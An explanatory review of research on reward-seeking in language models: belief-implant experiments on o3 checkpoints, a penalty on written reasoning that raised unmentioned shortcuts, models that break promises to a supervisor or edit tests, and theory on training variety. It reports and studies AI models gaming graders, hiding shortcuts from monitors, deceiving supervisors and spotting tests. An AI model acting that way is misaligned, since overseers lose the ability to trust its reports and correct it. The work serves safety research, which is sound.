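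Reward-seeking could therefore persist even with a perfect judge. It would show only on tasks without a grader, or with a grader that has a new flaw. Penalizing the model for a lapse might only teach it more about what graders check. With rubrics, too, a better judge stops a known trick from earning reward, but a model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do the task well both get full marks when they meet every criterion.

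The same model may reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simple habits in ordinary chat.

### A penalty on what the grader could see

A developer might try to detect reward-seeking by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

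The model could avoid the penalty by not taking a shortcut or not writing about it. A developer who checked only the written reasoning would have thought most of the problem had disappeared. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The figures don't show that the model was reasoning about its grader, because training can also teach a model to make penalized statements less often out of habit.

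Describing a grader in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because more capable models may recognize the setup. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4. But when a prompt said that a grader and users wanted different things, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

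### Two copies of a model, taught opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, instead changed what the model had learned about its grader. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides from a fictional world in which some authority prefers a certain way of writing code. They then used these documents to further train the model they wanted to test.

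The preferences concerned three style choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better. The authorities were the automated grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. The documents never described an AI model following a preference, because the tested model might then simply have imitated that model.

Early versions with one authority at a time failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences in each set of documents and trained a second copy of the model on the reverse. With $R$ as the share of programs that use style $f$, their measure is

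$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{other opposes it}) - R(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{other prefers it}).$$

Suppose the first copy, which learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users don't, uses them in 80% of its programs. The second copy, which learned the reverse, uses them in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. If both copies used double quotes 80% of the time, the gap would be zero, and a model that follows users has a negative gap. For the main results, the researchers convert the shares to log-odds, because a share already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

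They tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. Each copy then took 14 coding tests.

### Later checkpoints followed the grader more

Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap grew for all three pairs that included the grader. The estimated probability that each gap had grown was 100% to three decimal places. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (98%). The increase was clear on short programming problems, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

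Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

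| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint's behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate before it saw any of them. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

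### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method could identify a known preference by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, because the original model already favored the grader.

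They also tested two models that the AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned more than how to edit tests.

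A larger gap in later o3 checkpoints might have simpler causes, and the researchers examined several:

- **Longer reasoning.** Later checkpoints still had larger gaps when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length.
- **Better memory of the documents.** When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. But on ten of the coding tests, later checkpoints brought up the documents more often in their reasoning. Among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share rose from about 1% to 11%.
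- **More believable documents about graders.** The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, by a similar amount for every authority.

Memory is the hardest of these to rule out. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. But on each of the ten tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified. Those few may also be the answers in which the grader mattered most.

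The main evidence comes from one training run, and the effect did not appear in a different model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after its training on checkable tasks. That training did not make the model follow its grader more. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents and training many times, warn that either could explain a negative result on a new model.

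### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

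*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same question with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be an output's score for some trait, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. The average trait score then changes by

$$\Delta\bar s = \operatorname{Cov}(w,s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance measures *selection*, the change caused by the policy writing different outputs. The other term measures *transmission*, the change in score for the same output. Transmission matters for traits inside the model, since the same text can activate an internal feature more strongly after training.

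Suppose 10% of outputs have a trait, and their average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the rest. If $w$ is 1 plus the output's reward minus the overall average, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so one update raises the trait's share from 10% to 11.8%. The trait spreads as long as outputs that have it score higher on average, even if it didn't cause the higher scores.

The paper tested the equation on a model learning to solve math problems. The experiment tracked features in the model's twelfth layer and trained only later layers, so transmission was zero. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately predicted how the features changed.

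Selection may also explain why variety matters. In this invented example, a developer divides 1,000 training updates equally among a number of tasks. Each task has its own skill, which the model practices only on that task. The model can also work out what the grader checks, an approach it practices on every task but that starts out 100 times rarer than each skill. Every 100 updates of practice double the weight of a skill or approach.

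| Number of tasks | Growth of each task's own skill | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold | 0.01 |
| 2 | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2-fold | 1,024-fold | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.07-fold | 1,024-fold | 9.6 |

The example assumes that both approaches earn the same reward and that practice in reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can still win when it starts out rarer if there is more variety, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

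Careful reading and arithmetic also help on many tasks, so training on a variety of tasks should favor them too. Whether reward-seeking spreads depends on how much it adds to the score once the model has those skills. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it compared longer with shorter training and did not change the variety of tasks. A direct test would train some copies of a model on ten tasks and others on a thousand, for the same number of updates, then measure the gap in each copy.

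### What implanted beliefs leave open

Critics can object that the experiment changes the model it is meant to measure, since each tested copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of fictional documents. Its behavior shows what the model would do if it held the beliefs in those documents, which may differ from what it believes about real graders. Højmark and colleagues reply that a bias in the documents can't explain the change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same ones. This answers much of the objection, but the same documents might still affect later checkpoints differently. The researchers also didn't compare the models broadly on unrelated prompts before and after this training, and they expect that more capable models may notice implanted beliefs.

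Evidence from models without implanted beliefs is less direct. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their answers. Højmark and colleagues also cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic found internal signals related to grading. Suppressing these signals changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. Anthropic reports that the behavioral changes were mostly in style and presentation, with no severe increase in misbehavior.

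A developer could distinguish a fixed trick from reward-seeking by changing what the grader rewards and describing the change where the model can find it, such as in a file it can open. A model with a fixed trick would keep using it until further training removed it, while a reward-seeker that found the file would switch at once, even to exploits it had never practiced. The developer could then suppress the model's internal signals related to grading. If those signals drive the behavior, the model should stop switching but still be able to do the task.

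Even a clear switch wouldn't show why the model follows its grader. It might treat approval as a goal in itself, or seek it to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A test could separate these motivations only if they led to different choices, for instance if the model could get a high score now but would be modified later as a result.
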